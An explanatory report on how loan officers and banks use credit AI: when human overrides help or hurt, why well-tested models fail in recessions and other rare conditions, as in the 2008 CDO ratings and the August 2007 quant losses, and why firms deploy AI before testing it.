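Loan officers did better when they recorded information that would be hard to put in a database. For example, one wrote that a borrower's debts had grown because of a house renovation that was now finished. Explanations like this, including those for lawsuits or unusual cash flows, were associated with extra profit of 0.44 per cent of the amount lent. Notes about relatives who would help with repayments were associated with an extra 0.46 per cent.

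### When overrides lose money

Chen and colleagues also identified circumstances in which officers did worse relative to the AI. In July 2024, halfway through the period they studied, the company began giving the default rate of an officer's recent loans as much weight as the number approved when it assessed officers. Loan quality had not previously been an explicit part of the assessment. The table shows how each circumstance was associated with the officers' contribution to profit, as a percentage of the amount lent. An asterisk marks figures that are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

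| Circumstance | Whole year | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer explains a lawsuit or odd cash flow | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Officer notes family support | +0.46 | +0.20* | +0.79 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31* |
| Officer has fallen behind colleagues in approvals | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
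| Officer asks for documents the AI has processed | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Officer decides at the busiest hours | −0.23 | 0.00* | −0.60 |

Shared origins probably made officers lenient, since local knowledge should have raised profits instead of lowering them. This negative effect on profits shrank after the company began to reward quality. The pressure to keep up with colleagues remained, perhaps because the number of approvals still counted for half of the assessment. The company also displayed each officer's progress on a large screen in the meeting room.

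Other problems grew after July. Chen and colleagues think that officers who had more to lose from a bad loan trusted the AI less and tired themselves out. At about the same time, the company also separated the department that approved loans from the one that found customers, so the new assessment may not explain all of the changes.

When officers ask for documents that the AI has already processed, the researchers interpret this as a sign of algorithm aversion, but that is doubtful. An officer who checks a bank statement could find a clerk's typing error, and officers may ask more often when an application looks strange. The link also lost statistical significance when the researchers considered all of the circumstances together. A bank that discouraged such requests could make overreliance worse.

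Competition can also lead lenders to override a model. In the trade-credit experiment, lenders with the slider took on worse credit risks among customers whom other lenders were also pursuing, but they gained more future sales orders from those customers. Costello and colleagues point out that lenders may accept more risk to win business, whereas a model trained only to predict late payment does not account for sales. A lender may therefore have deliberately made an override that the risk department sees as a mistake.

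People can also misuse good information when they have no conflict of interest. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an editors' summary of 39 papers in the journal *Management Science*, describes experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues on forecasting demand. Participants tended to average their own forecast with the algorithm's using fixed weights, whether or not they had useful information that the algorithm lacked. They therefore departed too much from the algorithm's forecast when they had no such information and too little when they did. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem. Similarly, a loan officer who knows that an algorithm's score already includes a borrower's other debts has less reason to mark the borrower down for them again.

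### Attention and the form of the advice

A more accurate model can make its reviewer less careful, and the bank's final decisions can get worse as a result. Suppose a model is wrong on 10 of 100 loan applications and a careful officer catches seven of the mistakes, leaving three. The bank then switches to a model that is wrong on only five. If the officer checks less carefully and catches only one, four mistakes remain.

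Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* developed a mathematical model of overreliance on AI and tested it on 181 professional recruiters who reviewed 44 CVs. According to the summary in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), recruiters who trusted a high-performing AI too much screened CVs less well. The study did not test bankers, but they also have to judge applicants with help from a system that is usually right.

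How a system presents its advice also affects people's attention. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues gave about 300 chess players two kinds of help. In some games an AI revealed the best move at critical moments, and in others it only warned that the moment was critical. Revealing the move helped more at the time, but players made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. The warnings improved later moves as well, and gave expert players more than 70 per cent of the immediate benefit of being shown the move.

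A bank could likewise flag an application for closer inspection without recommending a decision. Loan officers might not respond as chess players did, though, because loan applications don't follow from one another as chess moves do. Less experienced players also gained less from the warnings, so a bank with many new officers might see little benefit.

In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) tested a different approach on 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors. Participants read simplified versions of real loan applications and earned 10 cents each time they correctly predicted whether the borrower had repaid on time. Some had no AI help, some saw the AI's numerical score, and others saw only whether the score was above a cutoff of 30, 50 or 70 per cent.

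Specialists who saw only whether the score was above or below 50 per cent were the most accurate. They beat those who saw the full score by 4 percentage points and those without AI by 6. They also decided about 7 per cent faster than those who saw the full score.

Less information produced better decisions because people often misjudge what a score implies. If the AI puts the chance of repayment at 55 per cent, a cautious officer may refuse the loan, even though the experiment's payment scheme rewards approving any applicant who is more likely than not to repay. If she sees only "above 50 per cent", she can't tell that applicant from one with a score of 90, whom she would approve without hesitation. The simpler signal moves her towards the right decision in borderline cases and rarely changes her mind in clear ones.

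The right cutoff depends on the cost of each mistake. The bank in the earlier example should lend only if the chance of repayment exceeds about 97 per cent, so a signal set at 50 per cent would be useless to it. Simplifying the score also hides whether a recommendation was strong or marginal. That did little harm in this experiment because the specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked. But a loan officer who has just learned that an applicant's main customer is closing down would want to know whether the score was 51 or 99.

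### The case for leaving the model alone

The results of this experiment also support letting the AI decide by itself. The specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked, so an ideal decision-maker would have approved everyone with a score above 50 per cent. Dreyfuss and Hoong report that the 4-point improvement closed 40 per cent of the gap between the specialists and this ideal. This implies that even with the best display, specialists with the final say did about 6 points worse than that rule would have.

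*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared automated and human underwriting in a randomised experiment on real car loans. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2 per cent higher profits and had 6.8 per cent lower default rates, though people and the algorithm performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans. According to Chen and colleagues, the human underwriters did worse overall because they handled complex data less well and had an incentive to underprice loans to win business. The underwriters did not review the algorithm's advice, so the experiment cannot show how well they would have done as reviewers.

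The small-business study seems to favour human review, but its evidence of benefit is weaker than its evidence of harm. The researchers had to estimate what each loan would have earned on the AI's terms, since nobody can observe it. They assumed that a customer with half the credit limit would have borrowed half as much, which makes officers who set higher limits than the AI look better whenever borrowers repay. When they assumed instead that customers would borrow the same amount, up to the AI's limit, the estimated benefit of knowing about family support fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. The estimated harms from shared origins and from falling behind colleagues remained significant.

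The researchers also assumed that the money would have been repaid equally well if the company had followed the AI. The estimate therefore includes little or no benefit from the AI refusing people who went on to default, although avoiding defaults is one of the main reasons to refuse a loan. Profit here means repayments minus the sum lent, so the extra 1,044 yuan per loan must also cover the officer's pay, including for the half-hour meeting.

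These objections do not justify removing people everywhere. The small-business lender brought officers back after trying full automation, and discretion helped the trade-credit lenders with customers who had few public records. Keeping a person involved can also be inexpensive. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a study by Bianchi and Brière of an automated adviser that suggests when investors should rebalance their portfolios. Letting investors decide, instead of rebalancing automatically, cost them very little.

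A lender could combine the two approaches by using the model to decide routine applications and sending officers only those where they are likely to have more information than the model. The evidence suggests starting with applicants who have little credit history and cases where the model's reasons conflict with its recommendation. Officers would also have more time for each case. None of these studies tested that arrangement as a whole, and officers would not see the model's mistakes on applications that look routine.

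### Customers trust advice from a banker

Human review can change what customers do even when it does not improve the advice. Yang and colleagues worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering whether to let customers invest in personal loans. A machine learning model produced investment advice, which bank advisers could then revise. Their revisions changed the kind of advice considerably but did not lower its average quality.

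The researchers then invited customers at the bank to invest money provided for the experiment. Each customer made a first decision, received advice and made a final decision. Customers followed the advice more closely when they learned that it came from an adviser and an AI together than when it came from the AI alone, especially for riskier investments. Following it more closely left them better off.

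Customers followed the joint advice about as closely when the bank said it came from a human adviser alone, so they did not seem to think that a banker and an AI together gave better advice than a banker. A further online experiment suggested that the adviser's involvement made people feel more comfortable, and that this comfort mattered more than any judgement about quality.

In this case, the advice was good enough that following it helped. But the same comfort could lead customers to follow bad advice, and the researchers acknowledge that the effect could work "for better or worse". A bank that adds a hurried adviser to an unreliable system might increase its customers' overreliance while appearing to protect them.

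### Reviewers in a recession

None of these studies tested human review in a recession or other rare conditions. The small-business study covers loans from a single year, and too few went unrecovered for the researchers to examine whether officers raised or lowered the risk of default. Costello and colleagues say their experiment was too short to show the long-run effects of discretion. The studies can help a bank decide how to use its officers in ordinary years, but they are weak evidence that officers would protect it in a crisis.

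Suppose a slump raises the model's error rate from 5 to 30 per cent, while the officer in the first example still accepts 80 per cent of wrong advice and rejects 7 per cent of right advice. By the review formula, her review now helps, but it only lowers the error rate to about 29 per cent. To protect the bank, she would have to become much more suspicious of the model just as it began to fail, and she may see no sign of the failure in a single application.

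Officers' own information may also become less reliable in a recession. A son who has promised to help with his father's repayments could lose his job just as his father's shop loses its customers. The Chinese officers made larger, cheaper and longer loans than the AI recommended, which is profitable while nearly everyone repays but increases losses when many borrowers default.

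## Why does a model that passes its tests fail in rare conditions?

A model can pass its tests and still fail in rare conditions because tests usually contain few or no rare cases, and those cases barely affect the overall score. More data of the same kind does not help much, since a million loans from years of steady growth include none from a recession. A model can also fail because many firms use similar models and all try to sell at once.

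### An average can hide the most expensive errors

Suppose a bank's model makes 100,000 decisions a year. It gets 1 per cent of the ordinary ones wrong, and each of those errors costs $100. It also handles 500 rare cases and gets 60 per cent of them wrong, and each of those errors costs $100,000.

| Cases | Decisions | Errors | Cost per error | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99,500 | 995 | $100 | $99,500 |
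| Rare | 500 | 300 | $100,000 | $30,000,000 |
| All | 100,000 | 1,295 | | $30,099,500 |

The model is right 98.7 per cent of the time, yet the rare errors cause more than 99 per cent of the loss.

A bank that picks models by accuracy can choose one that loses more money. Suppose the developers offer a replacement that gets 0.7 per cent of ordinary cases wrong but 80 per cent of rare ones. Accuracy rises to 98.9 per cent, but the yearly loss also rises, from about $30 million to about $40 million.

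The bank could address this by weighting each error by its cost, but it would first need a test with enough rare cases to measure the model's error rate on them. A random test of 1,000 decisions contains about five rare cases. If the model gets three of the five wrong, its true error rate on rare cases could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 95 per cent.

### What 10,000 clean tests prove

Often the expensive failure never occurs during testing. Surgeons have the same problem when a new operation has not yet harmed anyone. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of a formula called the "rule of three" and credited it to Hanley. If a failure has not occurred in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its probability is about 3/n.

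The rule follows from a short calculation. If each case fails with probability p, and the cases are independent, the chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

After 10,000 clean tests, the limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If the bank then uses the model for two million decisions, 600 failures would still be consistent with the test results. To lower the limit to one failure in two million decisions, the bank would need six million clean tests.

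Six hundred is an upper limit, not a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a deliberately cautious figure can backfire when people use it in later calculations, and recommends combining the test record with everything else they know. A bank that has seen similar software fail once in 50,000 cases should take that into account. If the developers know that no test applicant earned a foreign salary, the clean record should not reassure them about the ship's engineer in the earlier example.

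The formula also requires the tests to be independent of one another and to resemble the cases the model will handle later. Financial data often violate both conditions.

### Five mortgages and one recession

If a bank holds five mortgages, each with a 5 per cent chance of default in a given year, and the defaults are independent, the chance that all five default in the same year is 0.05⁵, or one in 3.2 million. If the five borrowers work at the same factory and default only when it closes, the chance is one in 20. Each mortgage is equally risky in both cases, so the bank cannot tell from records of individual defaults which figure to use.

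Most borrowers fall between these extremes, because a recession affects all of them to some degree. Suppose each borrower has a 2 per cent chance of default in a good year and a 32 per cent chance in a recession year, and nine years in ten are good. The average is still 5 per cent, but all five borrowers now default together about once in 3,000 years, more than a thousand times as often as they would if their defaults were independent.

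A bank could easily miss that defaults cluster in recessions. If one year in ten is a recession on average, about a third of ten-year records would contain no recession. A bank with such a record would see a default rate of 2 per cent and no sign of clustering, whether it had 1,000 loans or five million.

The number of years matters more here than the number of loans. If a model has worked for ten years without a serious failure, the bank has ten observations of the economy, or fewer if one year resembles the next. The rule of three is too rough for so few observations, but the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 26 per cent for the chance of a serious failure in any year. A model could therefore work for ten years without a serious failure even if such failures happen about once every four years on average.

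### How risky mortgages became AAA securities

Rating agencies made this mistake on a large scale before 2008. They used statistical models, not machine learning, to grade securities built from American mortgages, and gave many of them AAA, the highest grade.

Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2008), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain the construction with two bonds. Each bond pays $1 unless it defaults, in which case it pays nothing, and each has a 10 per cent chance of default. A bank pools the bonds and sells two claims on the pool, known as tranches. The junior tranche loses its dollar if either bond defaults, and the senior one only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche has a 1 per cent chance of default, so the bank has made a fairly safe security out of two risky ones. If the bonds always default together, the chance is 10 per cent, the same as for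 a single bond.

Banks then repeated the process by pooling tranches of mortgage securities and selling new tranches of that pool, a structure called a collateralised debt obligation (CDO). *The Dark Magic of Structured Finance* (2010) gives an example with 100 mortgages that each have a 5 per cent chance of default. A tranche that fails only if ten or more of them default has a 2.8 per cent chance of failing. A new tranche created by the same rule from a pool of 100 such tranches has only a 0.05 per cent chance of failing.

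That result depends on the 5 per cent being right. If the true mortgage default rate is 6 per cent, the same arithmetic gives a failure rate of 7.8 per cent for the first tranche and about 25 per cent for the second. An error of one percentage point in the default rate makes the supposedly safe security fail about 450 times as often, even with all defaults assumed independent.

The agencies knew that defaults were not independent, so their models included a correlation between securities, ranging from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always moving together). *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011), which draws on 87 interviews, reports that Standard & Poor's (S&P) assumed a correlation of 0.3 for securities backed by the same kind of lending, such as subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit). Moody's used a similar figure. One interviewee said that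 S&P had based its figure partly on its existing practice for companies in the same industry.

At the time, a correlation of 0.3 looked cautious, because an estimate from losses on pools of American home loans between 1995 and 2002 was only 0.06. But the United States had not had a large nationwide fall in house prices since the Great Depression, so those losses could not show how mortgages would behave during such a fall.

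Around 2006, specialists at one of the agencies modelled the mortgages underneath the securities, instead of treating each security as if it were a company's bond, and found a correlation of about 0.8. They regarded their method as simplistic and were not responsible for rating these CDOs, so they never wrote the result up. Another interviewee told MacKenzie that even a correlation of 0.5 would have made it unprofitable to create CDOs from the riskier tranches.

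The correlation was so high because the first round of pooling had already diversified away most of the local risk. Each mortgage security combined loans from many places, so one town's factory closure hardly affected it. The remaining risk was mostly that of a national slump, which all the securities shared. Pooling the securities again in a CDO could not reduce that risk, but the rating models counted the benefit of diversification a second time. MacKenzie traces this to how the agencies divided the work. One group rated the mortgage securities, and another took those ratings as given when it rated the CDOs.

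### Predicted and actual defaults

Coval and his co-authors report that Fitch, the third large agency, assumed in its CDO model that AAA debt would default at a rate of 0.02 per cent a year. Until the crisis began, the record seemed to support this assumption. By September 2007, only 0.04 per cent of S&P's AAA mortgage securities had ever defaulted, according to S&P's own figures in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the report of a US Senate investigation. The table compares these figures with later results from MacKenzie and from *aaa tranche subprime science revisited* (2018), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog.

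| Measure | Per cent |
|---|---|
| Yearly default rate Fitch assumed for AAA debt | 0.02 |
| Defaults among S&P's AAA mortgage securities up to September 2007 | 0.04 |
| Average loss on AAA subprime mortgage securities by December 2013 | 0.42 |
| CDOs of asset-backed securities from 2005 with an "event of default" | about 30 |
| The same for CDOs from the first half of 2006 | over 40 |

The rows measure different things. An event of default usually means that the CDO's assets have become worth less than the face value of the tranches originally rated AAA. It is not the same as a missed payment, but it should still almost never happen to debt with a yearly default rate of 0.02 per cent. Fideres' *structured credit ratings*, a consultancy's analysis, puts defaults among S&P's AAA-rated CDOs of 2006 at 5,000 times the predicted rate. The ratio partly reflects how small the prediction was, since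 5,000 times one in 10,000 is a half.

Ordinary AAA subprime securities lost less than the usual account of the crisis suggests. More than six years after the market collapsed, they had lost less than half a per cent on average, although even that is high for AAA debt. The heavy losses were concentrated in the CDOs, where the rating agencies had applied the same kind of reasoning twice.

Coval and his co-authors reproduced this pattern in a simulation. They created 40 pools of 100 bonds, each with a 5 per cent chance of default over five years, divided each pool into tranches, and then built a CDO from the middle tranches. When they doubled the chance of default to 10 per cent, the senior tranches of the original pools lost 0.01 per cent of their expected payout, while a tranche of the CDO that had also qualified for AAA lost half.

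The failure had other causes besides bad statistics. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* analysed 916 CDOs and found that the AAA tranches were on average 12.1 per cent larger than one agency's own model implied. CDOs with larger adjustments later performed worse. In these cases, people overrode a model that was already too optimistic and made the ratings even more optimistic. *Credit Rating Crisis 2009* found that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded, which suggests that some issuers shopped around for a generous rating. But more than 80 per cent of tranches had two or three ratings, so shopping can explain only part of the failure.

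Luo, Tang and Wang (2009) concluded in *CDO (Mis)Pricing* that a model allowing for a hidden factor behind many defaults at once would have reduced the amount of AAA debt, if its users had adequate historical data. They simulated such a model and compared the results with the record of 279 CDOs. Historical data were scarce because large-scale subprime lending was new. It grew from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, a decade in which house prices mostly rose.

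### Credit models in the pandemic

Distribution shift can make a model fail even when it has plenty of data. Lenders usually check for it by comparing today's applicants with the people whose records they used to build the model. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes how they periodically compare the distributions of attributes, such as income, in the two groups. This check can detect a change in who applies, but it doesn't use repayment data, so it can't detect whether similar applicants have become more or less likely to repay.

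*A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) separated these kinds of change in Brazilian credit data from the credit bureau Experian. Applicants' characteristics had been drifting since the start of the data, well before the pandemic. From February 2020, a larger share of the total shift came from changes in who repaid. The researchers speculate that this was because banks and credit bureaus introduced measures to help customers. They did not measure how much money lenders lost as a result of the shift.

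If *Bank transactions embeddings help to uncover current macroeconomics* (2021) is right, the pandemic could have made credit models wrong in either direction. A borrower with a good score might lose his job and default, which is the paper's example. Another might also lose his job but receive a payment holiday and appear punctual. The paper attributes such errors to the design of banks' models. Some scored individual applicants and others forecast the performance of a whole portfolio, but neither type corrected for the state of the economy.

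Lenders also learn late that repayment has changed. Default usually means three missed payments within 12 months, so a bank that waits for proof that its model has stopped working will keep approving loans with it.

### Do newer models cope better?

Newer models do better in some tests of unusual conditions, but what the researchers tested matters. In a recession, for example, a credit model may still rank borrowers from safest to riskiest as well as before, but wrongly estimate how many will default.

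The bank from earlier sections earns £300 on a sound loan and loses £9,000 on a bad one, so it makes £114 on average from a borrower with a 2 per cent risk of default. If a recession doubles every borrower's risk, their ranking stays the same, and the model still passes a test of ranking. But this borrower now has a 4 per cent risk, and the bank loses £72 on average by lending to him.

*Predicting Consumer Default* (2019) explains that conventional credit scores show only how risky a borrower is relative to others, so they cannot forecast a rise in overall defaults. The paper's deep-learning model can forecast the total because it estimates each person's probability of default. But at the height of the 2007–2009 recession, defaults were somewhat higher than the model predicted.

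*Predicting Credit Spreads and Ratings with Machine Learning* (2025) found more favourable results when it tested models on Chinese companies during the pandemic years of 2020 to 2022. Every machine learning model was better than a traditional credit rating model at predicting credit spreads, the extra interest that investors demand for lending to a riskier company. Information from outside the companies' accounts improved the predictions further.

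The researchers trained these models on a rolling six-month window, so the models began learning from pandemic data soon after the pandemic began. A consumer lender lacks this advantage. Markets keep producing new credit spreads, but a bank that retrained its loan model every six months would not yet know which of its recent borrowers would default. Beating an older model in a crisis also doesn't show that the new one was accurate enough to rely on.

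For *Stress-Testing AI Models* (2025), Ankura, a consulting firm that sells such tests, trained a machine learning model on loans made through the American platform Lending Club between 2007 and 2018. The firm then altered borrowers' details, such as their incomes and debts, to imitate the pandemic. The model's ranking score fell from 0.718 to 0.677, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Of the borrowers it flagged as likely to default, the share who did so fell from 53 to 40 per cent.

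Ankura's figures are weaker evidence about recessions than they look, because its published counts contain the same number of defaults, 38,583, before and after the simulated shock. The test therefore seems to show how the model performs when borrowers' details become misleading, rather than when more borrowers default.

Average accuracy is also misleading in the same counts. In normal conditions the model was right 79.2 per cent of the time, but it missed 88 per cent of the defaults. Approving every application would have been right 79.0 per cent of the time. Under stress, the model's accuracy fell to 76.4 per cent, worse than approving everyone.

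Much of the research on credit scoring compares types of model on a given set of loans, so it can't settle why a model fails in rare conditions. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) contrasts this long line of research, which includes a comparison of 41 models on eight datasets, with a smaller body of work on distribution shift. It also cites a warning from earlier research about mixing time periods. If developers shuffle loans from all years before setting some aside for testing, the model trains on loans from the same slump it is later tested on, which it won't be able to do for the next slump.

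Language models may be particularly weak at market turning points. Chen, Green and colleagues found that the models' stock forecasts put too much weight on recent returns. A long rise in prices would therefore tend to make the forecasts more optimistic just before a fall.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Two models can get the same score on every ordinary test and then behave differently in a recession. Suppose one loan model relies mainly on income and another mainly on savings. In good years, people with high incomes also tend to have savings, so the two models approve nearly the same people and are equally accurate. In a recession, many borrowers lose their income, but those with savings can keep paying for a while. The model that relies on savings would then do better, but the bank could not have predicted this from the test scores.

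D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification. A procedure for building models is underspecified when it could produce many different models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. Arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that training starts from, then determine which model the developers get.

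Their simplest example is a standard formula for epidemics. Early on, the number of cases grows at the rate

β − 1/D,

where β is the number of people each patient infects per day and D is the number of days a patient stays infectious. A disease with β = 0.2 and D = 10 therefore grows by 0.1, or 10 per cent a day. So does a disease with β = 0.6 and D = 2. Early case counts fit both equally well, but the formula implies that about 15 per cent of the population will be ill at the peak of the first epidemic and only about 1.5 per cent at the peak of the second.

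D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in real medical data. They built 1,000 versions of a model that predicts pressure inside the eye from a person's genes. Many genetic variants are nearly duplicates of one another, and each version used a different selection from these near-duplicates. All 1,000 did about equally well on British people like those in the training data. Their results varied far more on people from other backgrounds, and a version's score on the British group was only weakly correlated with its score on the other group (0.135).

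These were simple linear models, so underspecification also affects models other than neural networks. The researchers found it in systems for recognising images, reading medical scans, processing language and predicting illness from health records. None of their examples came from finance. But credit data contain many variables that rise and fall together in ordinary times, like income and savings, and variables that moved together caused the problem in the genetic model.

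Underspecification differs from the other problems because the right model may already be among the candidates. If a bank has built 20 equally accurate models, one of them may work well in a recession, but the bank has no reason to choose it over the others. To tell them apart, the bank would need to test them on cases where their predictions differ, for example applicants with high incomes and no savings.

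### When similar models cause the losses

In August 2007, investment funds that used quantitative models suffered sudden losses that their own trading probably caused. The funds bought some shares and bet against others in amounts meant to cancel out the effect of a general rise or fall in the market. They lost heavily on Tuesday 7 and Wednesday 8 August, although the stock market moved little (Khandani and Lo, 2007, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*). The losses continued on Thursday, and prices partly recovered on Friday. The following week, the press reported that some of the most consistently profitable funds had lost between 5 and 30 per cent for the month.

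David Viniar, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, said the firm was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A standard deviation measures how much returns usually vary. If daily returns followed the bell curve that many risk models assume, a loss of 25 standard deviations would occur about once in 10¹³⁵ years. Several such losses in one week are overwhelming evidence against the model. *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) sets Viniar's remark beside a list of financial disasters going back to 1987, which suggests that supposedly impossible losses are fairly common.

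Khandani and Lo think the trouble began when at least one large fund sold its holdings quickly, perhaps because it needed cash to cover losses on mortgages. Other funds used similar methods and so held many of the same shares. The sale moved prices against them, and they began to sell too.

Borrowing made this much worse. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own money and borrows to hold $800 million of shares. If those shares fall by 2 per cent, the fund loses $16 million and has $84 million of its own left. To keep its holdings at eight times its own money, it must cut them to $672 million, which means selling $112 million of shares. That sale pushes prices down further, and some other funds that hold the same shares must then sell as well.

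Funds keep their positions secret, so Khandani and Lo tested the idea with a simple strategy of their own. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and bets against those that did better. The weight of each of N shares in the portfolio is

weight = −(1/N) × (the share's return yesterday − the average return yesterday).

This fixed rule involves no machine learning, yet it also lost heavily that week. Its losses support the view that the trouble came from what the funds had in common, not from a fault in one firm's software.

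The strategy had shown no sign of stress in August 1998, when a similar spiral of forced sales ruined funds that traded bonds. A fund that tested its model on the 1998 crisis would therefore have found nothing wrong. In the following years, far more money went into these strategies, competition reduced their profits, and funds borrowed more to keep up their returns. The danger came from the number of similar funds, which historical share prices did not include.

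In a second paper, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of share trades to time the sales. They found signs of a short burst of selling on 1 August, from 10.45 to 11.30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August, from the start of trading until 1 p.m. From 8 August, traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell also seem to have withdrawn, so each sale moved prices further. They quote a 2007 analysis in which Rothman wrote that quantitative managers and models had ended up "creating our own contagion".

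Khandani and Lo call their explanation tentative because their evidence is all indirect. The partial recovery on 10 August supports it, since forced sales push prices away from their usual level only temporarily. If the models had stopped identifying good shares, there would have been no reason for prices to recover.

Strategies that bet on recent price movements reversing lost heavily in 2007. *Quant Bust 2020* (2020) reports that strategies of the same general kind lost heavily again when markets fell at the start of the pandemic, even though the 2007 losses were known. Some funds that bet on trends continuing made money. The paper rejects the idea that the losing funds failed because they had not used machine learning.

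More research can make some of these events less surprising. *WARNING* (2010), a paper on the limits of mathematical models in finance, gives August 2007 as an example, because a fund can at least try to estimate how many others hold the same shares. It contrasts that week with the autumn of 2008, when the US regulator temporarily banned investors from betting against certain financial companies. The ban eventually covered 799 securities. Funds whose models depended on such bets could not make them, and they could not have predicted the ban from earlier share prices.

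## Why do firms deploy AI before testing it on rare conditions?

Managers can gain by launching an AI system early even when the firm would do better to test it first. They get credit for the savings immediately, while a large loss is unlikely and would fall partly on other people. Competition, orders from senior executives and overstretched reviewers can also lead to early launches. Surveys leave little doubt that finance executives feel pressure to move fast, but they are weak evidence that this pressure causes failures.

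### When an early launch pays

Suppose a bank could launch a system m months early by skipping the tests on rare conditions, and would earn g in each of those months. The tests would prevent a loss L that otherwise occurs with probability p. If the person who decides bears a share s of that loss, an early launch pays for him when

g × m > s × p × L.

Suppose the system earns $2 million a month, testing takes three months, and launching without testing carries a 2 per cent chance of losing $500 million. Launching early earns an extra $6 million, but the expected loss is $10 million, so the bank should test. Someone who bears only half of the loss, however, weighs the $6 million gain against an expected loss of $5 million and launches. With these numbers, anyone who bears less than 60 per cent of the loss does better by skipping the tests.

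The formula assumes that the decision-maker receives the whole gain. That fits a firm whose customers or creditors would absorb part of the damage, but a manager inside the firm gets only a share of the gain. Suppose his bonus is 1 per cent of what the early launch earns, or $60,000. The worst the bank can do to him after a disaster is dismiss him, which would cost him $1 million. With a 2 per cent chance of disaster, his expected cost is $20,000, so he launches. If he had to repay 1 per cent of the bank's loss, his expected cost would be $100,000 and he would wait.

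Economists call this a principal-agent problem, because one party acts for another whose interests differ. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said in November 2026 that handing tasks to AI agents, which work with some independence, brings a new form of this old risk.

Financial firms do not agree on who should answer for an AI system's mistakes. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), only 18 per cent of financial firms placed primary responsibility on the regulated institution, compared with 38 per cent of regulators. Firms most often preferred to decide case by case. A manager working under such vague rules may reasonably expect to bear only a small share of any loss. However, these figures reflect opinions about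 who should be responsible and do not show who paid.

Skipping tests can also be the right choice for the bank as a whole. If the tests caught only half of the faults, they would save $5 million on average but cost $6 million in delay. The result also depends on p, which is usually a guess. If p is 1 per cent instead of 2, the expected loss is $5 million, so even tests that caught every fault would save less than the delay costs. The bank's own record could not show which figure is right, because by the rule of three, even 100 launches without a disaster would rule out only probabilities above about 3 per cent.

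### Fear of falling behind

Competition makes waiting more expensive. Suppose two banks are each considering the launch described above, and a bank that launches alone also takes $2 million a month in profit from the other. The table shows what one bank can expect, in millions of dollars, compared with both banks testing first.

| | Rival tests first | Rival launches early |
|---|---|---|
| Bank tests first | 0 | −6 |
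| Bank launches early | +2 | −4 |

A bank that launches alone earns $6 million from the system and takes $6 million from its rival, against an expected loss of $10 million, for a net gain of $2 million. If both launch, neither takes anything from the other, and each expects a net loss of $4 million. Whatever the rival does, the bank is $2 million better off launching early. But if both do so, both end up worse off than if they had tested. Making managers answer for losses would not solve the problem, because each bank in this example already bears its own loss in full.

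Executives report this kind of pressure. In May 2026 the consultancy PwC surveyed 1,004 executives at US financial companies with revenues of at least $500 million. According to Cyprus Mail's *Financial firms face AI workforce gap as job cuts loom* (2026), 90 per cent said companies needed to become more comfortable moving quickly. About 70 per cent said their own company was already moving faster to stay competitive, and 77 per cent said it still wasn't moving fast enough. PwC sells advice on adopting AI, so it benefits when executives feel they are behind. But it also told firms to set financial targets before investing instead of copying their competitors.

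The fear has some basis. S&P Global, whose ratings affect what banks pay to borrow, expects the financial positions of AI leaders and laggards to diverge within three to five years, and the gap to influence its credit ratings eventually. It estimates average efficiency gains of 10 to 25 per cent after investment costs. But in the same 2025 analysis, S&P said that AI had not yet affected banks' credit quality, and warned that hype could lead to poor investments.

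Companies that sell AI also encourage the fear of falling behind. An executive at the software company SAS warned in its *Study* that "no bank wants to become an 'also-ran' in this highly competitive race". He added that nearly half of banks were either using unproven AI or hesitating to use AI they had validated. That figure combines two opposite mistakes, so it doesn't show how many banks are rushing.

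### Orders from above

Senior executives can set a launch date before anyone knows how long testing will take. In PwC's survey, 58 per cent of executives said their firms planned to tie pay directly to productivity gains from AI. Some 43 per cent said workers used AI only when required, which suggests that many firms require it. Almost eight in ten expected their workforce to shrink by at least a fifth within five years. A department that has budgeted for those cuts would find it hard to delay the system meant to make them possible.

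Directors may know too little about AI to question a rushed deployment. AI Magazine (2026) cites McKinsey research in which 66 per cent of directors worldwide said their boards had little or no knowledge or experience of AI. By August 2025, only 39 of the 100 largest US companies had disclosed any board oversight of AI, though some of the others may have had oversight without disclosing it. Neither figure is specific to finance.

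### Savings are easier to see than averted losses

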